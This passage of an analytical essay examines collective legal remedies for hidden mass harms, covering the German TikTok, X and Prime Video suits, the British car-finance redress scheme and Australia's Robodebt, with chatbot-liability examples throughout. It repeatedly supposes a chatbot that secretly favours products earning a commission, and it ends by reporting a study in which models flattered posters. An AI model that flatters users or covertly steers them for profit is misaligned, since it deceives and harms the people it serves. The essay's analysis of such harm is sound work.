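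For the kettles, the association would do better to use the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which is also on the list. It prohibits misleading practices likely to make an average consumer take a decision he would not otherwise have taken, and it sets no minimum loss. It also bans undisclosed paid placement in search results. A company could dispute whether a chatbot's answer is a search result, but hiding the commission may well be misleading even if it is not.

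### SOMI's suits against TikTok and X

On 5 February 2025, three days after the ban on manipulation took effect, SOMI announced four suits in Germany against TikTok and X, seeking injunctions and damages. According to Spirit Legal's *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025), a press release from SOMI's lawyers, TikTok broke the new ban by using addictive design and intimate personal data to manipulate young users. SOMI also accused TikTok of spying on people who used the browser inside its app. SOMI accused X of using sensitive data for its recommendations without a legal basis, and of failing to report data breaches.

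SOMI wanted €500 to €2,000 for each of TikTok's roughly 20 million German users, and €750 to €1,000 for each of X's 11 million. If everyone had joined, the total would have been between €18 billion and €51 billion.

The AI Act claim against TikTok is more relevant to chatbots, and probably harder to prove. SOMI would need evidence that TikTok's techniques changed young people's behavior and that significant harm followed. The American states investigated for years and got much of their comparable evidence from Meta's internal research. No German court appears to have ruled on the claim by early December 2026.

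The Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed the damages suit against X in April 2026 without deciding whether X had broken the law. German law lets an association claim compensation only if consumers' claims are essentially similar, a test that resembles American class certification. Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) explains why the test is strict. The court first decides the common questions and specifies how consumers can prove that they qualify. An administrator then checks that proof and pays them, without assessing how badly each person was affected.

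SOMI sought compensation for non-financial harm under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The court thought this harm depended on too many personal facts, including how long each person had lost control of their data, how sensitive the data was, whether anyone had misused it, and whether the person affected had felt fear or distress. It refused to assume an average user, or to award everyone the same minimum amount and let those with larger losses sue for the rest.

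The court was right that these harms vary. A user whose hidden phone number reached a stalker has suffered much more than one who had already published hers. But millions of users will not sue one at a time, and those who never knew about the tracking can't claim it distressed them. SOMI might do better with a smaller claim. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, in a case about data taken from Facebook, that losing control of personal data is itself damage, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation. The Berlin decision can be appealed to the same court, which has not yet ruled on a similar collective case.

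Dutch judges have taken the opposite view. In October 2025 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal allowed SOMI and others to claim collectively for emotional and privacy harm in a case against TikTok, as MLex's *TikTok privacy case advances as Dutch court backs SOMI foundation* (2025) reports. The data protection claims still face an obstacle because, according to the law firm CMS, the EU's Court of Justice has been asked whether the GDPR permits opt-out suits. The Amsterdam court let the other claims continue in the meantime.

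In February 2026 SOMI also sued Meta in Germany over the "addictive design" of its AI chatbot and the use of people's posts to train its models, according to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026). If SOMI asks for compensation for distress or lost privacy, it may face the same objection as in the case against X.

### Proving why people paid

Claims for financial loss can also fail the similarity test, as the Prime Video case shows, even though financial losses are easier to calculate than distress. In February 2024 Amazon began to interrupt films and series with advertisements, and offered to remove them for €2.99 a month. The consumer association argued that Amazon had no right to make this change, and that the email announcing it had misled people into paying.

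In July 2026 the Bavarian court refused to hear the claim for customers who had paid extra. Amazon's records could show who paid but not why. Some people might have paid because the email misled them, and others because they hated advertisements. The court would not presume that the email was the cause, although it saw good reasons to make a company provide relevant facts that only the company knows.

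The court did say that personal differences are acceptable if an administrator can check them with standard documents. That would not help the kettle buyers, because no order record shows what they would have bought without the chatbot's recommendation.

The court agreed to hear a second claim, for customers who had not paid extra and had received a worse service, but dismissed it on the merits. Subscribers to a biased shopping assistant could bring this kind of claim.

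### People sorted by an algorithm

Some people may have no organisation that can claim compensation for them. An essay on the blog Transformative Private Law describes "inferred groups", which exist only because a model has sorted people by a predicted trait, such as susceptibility to compulsive spending. Members usually don't know they are in the group and may move in and out of it as the model receives new data.

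The Representative Actions Directive protects only consumers. It therefore leaves out workers scored by an employer's software, students ranked by a university's software and benefit claimants flagged for fraud by a government system. The GDPR protects people in all these roles, but only if the data relates to an identifiable person. An organisation also generally needs people's permission to claim compensation for them. The AI Act refers repeatedly to harm to groups but gives those groups no special right to sue. Someone who is neither a consumer nor identifiable in the data can therefore fall outside both routes to collective compensation.

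This gap exists but is probably narrower than it first appears. Even if a model learned its categories from anonymous data, a score that an employer attaches to a particular worker is personal data about her. If she finds out about it, she can complain to a regulator or sue for herself. The kettle buyer is a consumer, so an association can represent him even if the chatbot never received his name. The gap is widest for people dealing with an employer or the state who don't know that software has sorted them.

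The essay proposes that countries use opt-out suits for widespread harm and make it easier for organisations to show that they have public support, for example by counting "likes" on a web page. It also proposes grouping claimants by how badly they were affected. Its author has separately proposed letting other bodies, such as trade unions, sue on behalf of groups who are not consumers.

Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly flags 10,000 people, stopping payments to 2,000 of them and delaying payments to the rest. A union or charity with the right to sue could ask a court to stop the system and award a fixed sum to each person, with one amount for stopped payments and another for delayed ones. The agency's records would show who belongs in each group, so people would not need to know that software had flagged them. This would work well, and might satisfy the Bavarian court, because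 an administrator could check the records.

It would not work for a chatbot that had flattered some users into bad decisions, because no record shows how much each user was influenced. The proposal also can't help people when no law forbids what happened to them. A weak settlement of an opt-out suit could take away a claim people never knew they had, as the rent settlements may do to some American tenants.

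### Help with evidence, for some losses

A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even without proof of carelessness, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It also recognises that an injured person may not be able to find out what went wrong inside a complex system.

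A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but several rules make this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant documents. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

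Suppose a health chatbot tells a woman to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and she ends up in hospital. Her chat log would make her claim plausible, and the court could order the company to produce its test results. But the company might cite a 2021 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours rather than minutes, and a reader was hurt. The woman could answer that a chatbot is software, which the new directive expressly covers, and that its function is to produce answers.

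The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, invasions of privacy or discrimination. It therefore does not help the kettle buyer, the woman who moved her savings or the man with the hopeless business plan. It could help people with a hidden physical injury, such as an illness that got worse because a chatbot told them not to see a doctor, but only once somebody has connected the illness to the advice.

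The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 after failing to get agreement. The directive would have covered more kinds of loss than the product liability rules, wherever national law allowed claims for them. It would also have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused a system's output. But its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then decided what to do. The withdrawal therefore probably made little difference to people who follow a chatbot's bad advice.

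## The British car-finance redress scheme

German representative actions pay only people who sign up, which few victims of a hidden harm will do. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by ordering a redress scheme. In March 2026, Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), set up a scheme that requires car-finance lenders to search their records for customers whose dealers may have had a hidden reason to overcharge them. The scheme covers about 12.1 million loans, but legal challenges have delayed the payments.

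### A choice the borrower could not see

Loans pay for around 80% of new cars bought in Britain, according to the FCA. The dealer usually arranges the loan, and the lender pays the dealer a commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could set the interest rate within the lender's limits and earned more commission by setting a higher rate. The FCA estimated that 61% of car-finance agreements between April 2007 and January 2021 involved such an arrangement, according to *Statement of Facts and Grounds*, a court filing by the consumer group Consumer Voice.

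Suppose a woman borrows £10,000 over four years. The lender would accept 6% interest, but the dealer sets the rate at 10%. She pays £251.56 a month instead of £234.12, or £837 more over the four years. The lender passes £700 of this to the dealer. She knows her interest rate and monthly payment, but not that the dealer chose the rate or that a higher one earns him more. Like the chatbot that recommends the $48 kettle, he seems to be helping her while he profits from one of the options.

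The FCA estimated in 2019 that one common type of arrangement could add about £1,100 to the interest on a typical £10,000 loan.

### From a review to the Supreme Court

The FCA found the problem itself. It announced a review of car finance in April 2017 and reported in March 2019 that commission arrangements might be harming customers on a significant scale. It banned discretionary commission from 28 January 2021. The ban protected new borrowers but did not compensate earlier ones, most of whom still had no reason to think they had overpaid.

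The next step came from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints about financial firms. A customer must complain to the firm first, and can usually go to the ombudsman if the firm rejects the complaint or does not answer within eight weeks. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances. It has to consider the law, the regulator's rules and good industry practice, but it need not reach the same result as a court. The decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still sue.

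Each ombudsman decision covers one complaint, but firms are supposed to learn from it when they answer similar complaints, so a ruling on one loan can affect thousands of others. In January 2024 the ombudsman issued its first decisions on discretionary commission, in favour of the borrowers. The same month, the FCA began to investigate old loans across the industry and let lenders delay their answers to complaints. The delay gave the FCA time to look for a common solution, but many borrowers were still waiting more than two years later.

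One lender, Clydesdale Financial Services, asked the High Court to overturn an ombudsman's decision. It argued that the FCA's rules had required the dealer to disclose only that the lender would pay a commission. In December 2024 the judge disagreed and upheld the decision, including interest at 8% a year.

The Supreme Court then limited what borrowers could claim. On 1 August 2025, in *Johnson v FirstRand Bank* and two related cases, it held that a dealer who arranges a loan does not normally owe the customer the kind of loyalty that a solicitor owes a client, so an undisclosed commission was not a bribe.

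Marcus Johnson won on a narrower ground, under a consumer credit law that lets a court change a loan if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. His lender had paid the dealer £1,650.95, or 55% of the total cost of his credit. His documents promised a recommendation from a panel of lenders, but did not mention that one lender had the right of first refusal. The Court ordered the lender to repay the commission with interest, even though Johnson had not read the documents and the dealer had not used its discretion to raise his rate. The law on unfair relationships covers only credit, so a chatbot user who never read the terms of service could not use it to make the same argument.

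The Court also said that unfairness depends on the facts of each case, and that an undisclosed commission does not always make a loan unfair. Judges could hardly apply this test to millions of loans one by one. Two days after the judgment, the FCA said it would consult on a compensation scheme.

### What lenders have to do

Section 404 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA create a redress scheme when firms may have broken their obligations widely or regularly, and customers have suffered losses that a court would remedy. The law firm HSF Kramer counts only two earlier industry-wide schemes, over the Arch Cru investment funds and the British Steel pension scheme.

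The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) sets out the final version, which covers loans made between 6 April 2007 and 1 November 2024. A loan may qualify if nobody properly told the borrower about one of three things:

- a discretionary commission arrangement
- a commission of at least 39% of the cost of the credit and 10% of the loan
- a tie that gave one lender exclusive rights or first refusal

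The rules leave out interest-free loans, commissions of £150 or less (£120 for loans before April 2014) and discretionary arrangements under which the dealer charged the lowest available rate.

Lenders must write to borrowers who may qualify, whether or not they have complained. Those who have not complained must reply to opt in. The FCA forecasts that borrowers will take up 75% of the money available, down from the 85% it assumed when it consulted. That would cost lenders £7.5 billion, at an average of £829 per loan. Only about 3% of iPhone owners claimed from Apple, but a letter from a borrower's own lender about several hundred pounds should get far more replies than an email about $25.

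Running the scheme would cost lenders another £1.6 billion. The FCA estimates that they would spend about £8 billion on administration if they had to resolve the same loans without it.

### Assuming that people lost money

The scheme's rules presume that a borrower lost money and use a formula to estimate how much, so she does not have to prove that she would have found a cheaper loan. The main evidence comes from about 230,000 loans made between January 2019 and January 2021. Interest rates on loans with the two types of discretionary commission the FCA studied were typically 20 to 24% higher than on comparable loans with a flat fee. To estimate the loss, the FCA reduces the rate by 17% for loans made since April 2014, which is about the reduction needed to correct a rate that is 20% too high. For older loans, it uses 21%.

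The £10,000 loan at 10% would therefore have cost 8.3% (10% × 0.83). At that rate, the borrower would have paid £357 less over the four years. Most borrowers receive the average of this estimated loss and the commission:

$$\frac{357+700}{2}\approx 528.$$

She would get £528 plus interest, well below the £837 that the dealer's choice cost her. Some county courts have instead recalculated loans at the lowest rate the dealer could have offered. That fits her case better, but it may overstate what borrowers lost in general, because lenders might have raised their lowest rates if dealers had not been able to charge more. The comparison with flat-fee loans partly accounts for this.

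The FCA included the commission in the redress calculation partly because of *Johnson*, and the commission can make up most of the payment. Grant Thornton's *Motor finance commissions* gives the example of a £15,000 loan with a 10% commission under the proposed rules. With interest, the estimated loss came to £500 and the commission to £1,987, and the borrower would have received the average of the two, £1,244. Only about 90,000 borrowers, whose loans most resemble Johnson's, will get the whole commission back.

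Caps reduce the payment in about a third of cases. Suppose another borrower also paid 10%, but his lender would have accepted a rate as low as 9%, so he overpaid by £210. The lender paid the dealer £200 in commission. The average of the estimated loss and the commission would be about £278, but one cap limits the payment to 90% of the commission, so he would receive £180 before interest.

If the problem was a high commission or certain kinds of tie, a lender can rebut the presumption by showing that no other lender the dealer worked with would have offered a lower rate. The FCA's *Further information for firms on the Motor Finance Compensation Scheme* (2026) says this requires evidence from the time of the loan. Under the same guidance, a lender that no longer knows how much commission it paid can estimate the amount from similar loans, and if it cannot, it must use a standard figure from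 the FCA, so losing its records does not let it avoid paying.

The evidence of harm is weaker for high commissions and ties than for discretionary commission. As Mercedes-Benz Financial Services UK points out in its legal challenge, the FCA accepted that its data did not establish that high commissions caused harm, and that it could not draw robust conclusions about losses from ties. The FCA still applied its estimate for discretionary commission to loans with high commissions or ties. This is probably the hardest part of the presumption to defend, although most of the eligible loans involved discretionary commission.

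### When the time limit starts

A borrower in England normally has six years from the end of a loan to claim that the relationship with the lender was unfair. Someone who borrowed in 2008 and finished paying in 2012 would have had until 2018, a year before the FCA published its findings. But under section 32 of the Limitation Act 1980, if the lender or its agent deliberately concealed a relevant fact, the six years start only when the borrower discovers the concealment or could reasonably have discovered it. If that was in 2024, the deadline would be 2030. Customers can usually complain to the ombudsman within six years of the event or, if later, within three years of when they knew or should have known that they had cause to complain.

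In court, the borrower would have to prove the concealment. Under the scheme, if a lender did not disclose the arrangement clearly and prominently, the rules treat it as likely that the lender concealed it deliberately and that the borrower could not have found out, unless the lender shows otherwise. The FCA reversed the burden of proof because it considered poor disclosure widespread and thought borrowers would find it very hard to produce evidence about it.

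Mercedes-Benz replies that "deliberately" requires an intention to conceal, and that a badly designed form may only be careless. It also argues that a redress scheme cannot revive claims that a court would reject as too late. The FCA accepts this, so the dispute is over whether its presumption extends the law or just makes the existing law workable. The presumption makes practical sense for a hidden harm, because the person who did not know about an arrangement is the least able to prove why they did not know. But Mercedes-Benz has a serious legal argument, and the tribunal may accept it.

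The requirement of deliberate concealment would matter for chatbots too. A company that hid its commission on kettles would probably meet it, but one that did not know its model flattered people would not, at least until it found out. English law separately extends the time limit for negligence claims, which can give people three years from when they could have learned the key facts, up to 15 years after the mistake.

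In 2025 the British government proposed a general ten-year limit on complaints to the ombudsman, with room for exceptions. Without an exception, the limit would exclude complaints about many of the older car loans. Some of the government's reforms to the ombudsman service are now before Parliament.

### Challenges from both sides

Three lenders and Consumer Voice are asking the Upper Tribunal to strike down all or part of the scheme. The lenders are the finance companies of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and the French bank Crédit Agricole.

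Mercedes-Benz says that the FCA ignored how carmakers' own finance companies work. These lenders often advertise one national rate for a model and subsidise it to sell more cars, so a buyer could not have found a better deal by shopping around. That is a reasonable objection to using one percentage for every lender. The company also complains that the FCA based its estimate on less than 1% of the loans made since 2007. This is less persuasive, because 230,000 loans are enough to estimate an average if they are representative.

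Consumer Voice argues that the loans behind the formula are not representative, so the formula pays too little. The loans come from a period when the FCA had begun to criticise the industry, and some lenders may have improved their behaviour. The data also came from 18 lenders that chose to take part. The FCA's own figures give this criticism some support. Before April 2014, the average rate was 13.6% with discretionary commission and 8.3% without it. The later gap was much smaller, at 10.5% against 9.1%. But these averages do not allow for differences between borrowers, so they cannot show that 21% is too low.

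The group also wants 8% interest a year. The scheme pays one percentage point more than the Bank of England's base rate, with a minimum of 3%. On a payment of £528, eight years of simple interest would come to £127 at 3% and £338 at 8%. Consumer Voice says borrowers will lose at least £4.6 billion in total, a figure that assumes 8% interest.

The claims industry also has an interest in the outcome. Consumer Voice's lawyers, Courmacs Legal, are acting for it without charge, but they also represent about 1.6 million people with car-finance claims, according to Solicitor News' *Legal challenge launched over FCA car finance redress scheme*. The FCA asked the tribunal to throw out Consumer Voice's case and accused both the group and Courmacs of a "want of candour" about their commercial motives, according to Holloway (2026), *FCA Motor Finance Challenge*. Consumer Voice told Car Dealer Magazine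 that it has no commercial interest in the result. The FCA warns borrowers that claims firms may take more than 30% of any compensation, which would be about £250 of the average payment. The tribunal still has to decide whether the FCA's estimate is sound, whatever anyone's motives.

The tribunal suspended parts of the scheme in July 2026, and lenders do not have to calculate or pay compensation until the case ends. It will hear the challenges from 16 February to 3 March 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). If the scheme survives and nobody appeals, the FCA expects payments to begin in 2027, ten years after it announced its review.

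While preparing its response to the challenges, the FCA found that it had miscategorised some loans when it calculated the 17% figure (Business Quarter, *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors*, 2026). It expects the correction to move the figure by less than one percentage point either way. A change of one point would alter the payment on the £10,000 loan by about £10. The FCA asked Barclays to pause the early settlement offers it had been making (Wraight, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*, 2026). A borrower who accepts an early offer gives up any further claim, so she could not benefit if the tribunal later made the scheme more generous.

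If the tribunal strikes down the whole scheme, the FCA assumes for now that there will be no replacement and lenders will handle complaints one at a time. The FCA acknowledges in *Legal challenges to motor finance compensation scheme* that this would affect people who do not complain. It could still use its supervisory powers to make lenders contact them.

### Could AI advice be handled this way?

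General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT appear to fall outside the Financial Ombudsman Service's remit in 2026, even when people ask them about money. The ombudsman mainly hears complaints about regulated services provided by FCA-authorised firms. General guidance on budgeting or pensions usually isn't a regulated service, and the companies behind these chatbots typically aren't authorised to give investment advice. If one of their chatbots told a woman to move her savings into a particular fund, the company might be breaking the law by advising without permission, but she still could not complain to the ombudsman. She could complain about her bank if its chatbot gave her the same advice.

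The FCA's power to order redress schemes has a similar limit. Mercedes-Benz argues that a scheme cannot cover services from before the FCA regulated them, which would exclude loans made before April 2014. The FCA disagrees, and can at least point out that another agency licensed lenders at the time. Chatbot companies have had no comparable licence, so if Parliament began requiring one before their chatbots could recommend financial products, this might not help people who had already followed bad advice.

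Licensing would also give companies a reason to look for harm. Under FCA guidance, it is good practice for financial firms to monitor their data for signs of widespread problems and deal with them promptly, according to Forvis Mazars' *Shaping the future of consumer redress*.

The kettle buyer needs a different regulator, because kettles are not financial products. In Britain this would be the Competition and Markets Authority. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law, and to order compensation, without going to court first. It can do this even if the company does not hold a licence.

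A similar scheme for chatbot users would still need records. A car lender has a signed agreement with the borrower's name, the interest rate and usually the commission. A chatbot company might have deleted the conversation, or might not know who was using a free account. It would often need to keep only a record of the product recommended, the commission, the model's instructions at the time and a way to contact the user, which would be less intrusive than keeping every conversation for years.

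The regulator would also need a way to estimate losses. The FCA learned from flat-fee loans what borrowers paid when the dealer had no reason to raise the rate. For kettles, the regulator could rerun the chatbot without its commission instruction, as experts in a class action might. If half the buyers would otherwise have chosen the $41 kettle, the company could pay every buyer $3.50, half the difference in price. The regulator could make no comparable calculation for the man with the hopeless business plan.

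## The Australian ombudsman and Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government used to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. These people could see the demand for money, but most could not tell that the method behind it was unlawful. An ombudsman investigated on his own initiative and had good evidence of the harm, but it continued for another two and a half years. In Britain, by contrast, an ombudsman's decisions on individual car loans helped start an industry-wide scheme.

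### How an average creates a debt

Australians on working-age benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records give a total for a whole year or period of employment. Robodebt compared those totals with the earnings people had reported. If someone did not reply or left gaps in their answers, the system spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

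Suppose a woman works in a shop for the first half of the tax year and earns $1,600 a fortnight (all sums in this section are in Australian dollars). She loses the job, correctly reports no income for the next 13 fortnights, and receives a benefit of $500 in each. Her employer's tax record shows $20,800 for the whole year, so the system assumes she earned $800 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the system calculates a debt of

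$$13\times\tfrac{1}{2}(800-100)=4{,}550.$$

She owes nothing, but she receives a demand for $4,550, possibly with a 10% recovery fee. The average would have been right if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. For some people with irregular earnings, averaging produced a smaller debt than they owed.

Robodebt was simple automation with no machine learning, and a clerk could have done the calculation by hand. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the ombudsman's report on the scheme, but the Department of Human Services, which ran Robodebt, expected to handle about 783,000 in 2016–17. The department also stopped using its legal powers to get payroll records from employers. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes from six or seven years earlier, although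 the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. A later public inquiry into the scheme called the removal of human intervention "a key factor in the harm it did", as Information Age reported.

Mr S, a casual security guard in Glenn's report, confirmed the tax office's figure online because it was correct for the year. He did not realise that the system would average it, and he received a demand for $3,777.43. Unlike the kettle buyer, he knew that something had happened to him. But to know that the demand was unlawful, he would have had to compare the calculation with the Social Security Act. He also could not see how many other people had received similar demands.

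### What the Ombudsman examined

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal departments and can recommend changes but not order them. The Ombudsman told Parliament that the office received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017. The department had sent debt notices to 126,571 people under the system in 2016, so there was about one complaint for every 380 people. Even so few complaints were enough to alert the office to the problem. On 10 January 2017 it opened an investigation on its own initiative (an "own motion" investigation), according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

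Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, published his report that April. He found that the department's first letters had left out the phone number of the team that could help and had not clearly explained the averaging. His report lists five people whose alleged debts fell from a combined $16,211 to $1,210 after they challenged them. People who complain are not a random sample, but errors this large were a clear warning. Glenn asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were too high, learned that it had not, and suggested that it test a sizeable sample.

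His report nevertheless called the debts "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS", the department. It also rejected claims that the system had a 20% error rate. It said that about 20% of the people contacted had explained the discrepancy and owed nothing, which was similar to the old manual process. But this figure counted only the mistakes that people had corrected before the department raised a debt, so the comparison could not reveal the main fault. If Mr S had paid without a challenge, or had never opened the letter, he would have been among the other 80%.

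The department accepted all eight of the report's recommendations, which were mostly about clearer letters and better help. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced that a second investigation had found "significant progress" on them, but the averaging continued.

The 2017 report did not directly address whether the law allowed the department to calculate debts this way. A draft had raised the question, but the final version left it out, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) treats the report as finding that the system complied with legislation, whereas the public inquiry thought that the report's silence and lack of clarity had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", as The Canberra Times reported. The minister responsible cited the report in defence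 of the scheme.

### What officials hid

That public inquiry was a royal commission, which can compel witnesses to testify. In 2023 it found that two departments had "acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office", as quoted in the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*. The second was the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy.

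The department's lawyers advised in 2014 that using averages to calculate benefits might not comply with the law. In 2017 the department got a more favourable opinion, which the royal commission considered wrong and attributed to pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. Officials gave the Ombudsman both opinions and said the earlier warning no longer applied because the plan had since changed. The plan had not changed in that way, and the officials withheld the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have shown this.

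The royal commission also heard that officials "effectively co-wrote" the Ombudsman's report, and one of them readily admitted trying to influence it, according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022). The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared another official of corruption, although the royal commission had made a similar finding against her. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

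This deception does not entirely excuse the Ombudsman's office. It had seen the 2014 warning, and it requested documents even though it could have demanded them under threat of a penalty. Glenn told the royal commission that he had still doubted the department's legal advice and should have referred the department to a tribunal.

Groves (2025), in *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, agrees that the office deserved strong criticism, but asks whether its silence about the law was a mistake it was entitled to make. This view has some merit, because an ombudsman is not a court, and an office that wrongly declared a major programme illegal would lose much of its authority. But Glenn could have written, without deciding the point himself, that the legal basis was in doubt and that a tribunal should settle it. That would have alerted welfare lawyers across the country.

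### A test case, then a class action

Some recipients had challenged their debts before an appeals tribunal and won, but each win usually helped only that person because the tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level welfare decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish the important ones. In an early court challenge, the department cut the claimant's debt to zero, which left the judge with little to decide. A department or company can keep using an unlawful method for years by conceding to the few people who challenge it.

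Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then brought a test case for Deanna Amato. In September 2019 the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, concluded that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts solely from averages and conceded Amato's case.

The test case seems to have done more to bring the scheme down than the class action, which Groves credits. The government had already changed course when lawyers filed the class action that month, although the prospect of one may have added pressure. The class action mattered more for compensation.

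Robodebt had collected more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily. Albanese put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in his statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, presumably because he included people who received a demand and did not pay. The government agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. Refunds were fairly easy to pay because the department had a record of everyone it had charged. The 2020 class action settlement added $112 million in compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, after the claimants' lawyers used evidence from the royal commission to challenge the first settlement.

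If 400,000 people shared these sums equally, each would get $280 from the first settlement and almost $1,190 from the second. Between the settlements, the evidence of what officials knew changed, but people's losses did not. This suggests that a settlement can greatly undervalue a claim when the defendant still holds the important documents.

### Which powers would have helped?

The ombudsman's power to investigate without a particular complaint worked as intended. The office noticed a pattern and began investigating within a few months of Robodebt's full launch, but it had trouble getting the truth from the departments.

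Australia later changed the law. Since February 2025, public servants have had to use their "best endeavours" to assist the Ombudsman, and agencies have had to give investigators direct access to relevant records, according to the Australian Public Service Commission. Investigators can search a department's computers themselves, including remotely, so they no longer depend on officials to choose the documents. Such a search would probably have found the instructions behind the 2014 advice.

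An ombudsman for chatbots would need similar access to a company's system prompts, training objectives, test results and commission agreements. The company's legal advice would be harder to get, because a private company can normally keep it confidential. This advice may matter less than it did in Australia, since a secret instruction to favour one kettle is good evidence whatever the company's lawyers thought of it.

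Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, told the Senate committee that the reforms were piecemeal because the Ombudsman still could not adjudicate complaints. But making the Ombudsman's 2017 recommendations binding would have achieved nothing, because the department accepted them all and the office had not recommended the right thing.

Binding powers are more useful once somebody has established the facts. In 2021, Finland's data protection ombudsman learned that police had tried out Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, on possible victims of child abuse. The ombudsman ordered the police to inform the people affected, who could hardly have complained about a search they didn't know about.

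Investigating Robodebt also required little technical skill. The ombudsman's staff could have used a spreadsheet to recalculate 400 randomly chosen debts from payslips. If they had found 30% of them too high, the true share would probably have been between 25% and 35%. Testing whether a chatbot steers its users would take more specialised staff. The royal commission recommended that departments open their algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. Either could make up for an ombudsman's lack of specialised staff.

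### Would an AI ombudsman hear from the victims?

To complain successfully, a person has to notice the harm, find the right office, gather evidence and keep going after a refusal. Robodebt recipients dropped out at every step. Letters about one woman's debt went to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. Others rang the department's general number because their letters did not give the right number. Ms H could not get payslips because her old employer had changed hands several times. Ms D had her payslips, but when she asked for a reassessment online, she got a text message at two in the morning saying the decision stood. She had to ask again before the department cut her debt from $2,203 to $332.

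Most people given bad advice by a chatbot would drop out at the first step because they would not notice the harm. Suppose 10,000 people lose money and 5% of them notice. If half of those remaining drop out at each of the three later steps, about 62 complaints succeed. A free, friendly ombudsman who removed every obstacle after the first would raise that to 500. The other 9,500 people would still get nothing unless the remedy also covered people who had not complained.

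Several proposals for an AI or digital ombudsman deal mainly with the later steps. *The Office for Responsible Technology*, published in 2018 by the British think tank Doteveryone, described a body that would step in when technology companies failed to resolve disputes. The body could act without a complaint only to audit how companies handle the complaints they receive. That would be little help to the kettle buyer, who doesn't know there is anything to complain about. The proposal's better idea is to open any remedy offered to one person to everyone affected by the same problem. One suspicious buyer could then win refunds for a million others, but someone would have to tell them they were eligible.

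In 2022, researchers at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley proposed an ombudsman who would settle complaints and keep a public record of AI incidents, according to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say*. In Canada, Badri Narayanan has similarly proposed pairing an AI ombudsperson with a national reporting platform. A public record could reveal a pattern that no single victim sees, but only if somebody reports the incidents. The Berkeley researchers partly address this. They point out that civil society organisations had uncovered most of the harmful AI systems found in recent years, and want such groups to be able to bring cases themselves.

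The *Submission to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper* (2023), by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, proposes a digital ombudsman to decide individual complaints and a separate AI Commissioner to investigate systemic problems, demand information, seek penalties and intervene against harmful products. The commissioner could act without a complaint. Companies with high-risk systems would also have to give the commissioner a risk assessment, though a shopping chatbot might not count as high-risk.

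Of these designs, CHOICE's seems the most likely to find hidden harm, because an office that handles complaints will find it hard to make time for people who don't complain. The kettle buyer would have to rely on the commissioner, who could routinely test shopping chatbots and demand the commission agreements of any company whose answers looked slanted. The drawback is that two offices can each assume the other is dealing with a problem, so the ombudsman would have to pass on patterns in complaints quickly.

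## What tests and experiments can prove

An official who tests shopping chatbots, as CHOICE's proposed AI commissioner could, will collect thousands of answers that each look reasonable. Statistics can show whether those answers favour a seller, and experiments can show whether answers like them change what people buy or believe. It is much harder to show that a slanted answer changed a particular person's decision.

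### Flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots flatter people and how the flattery affects them. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

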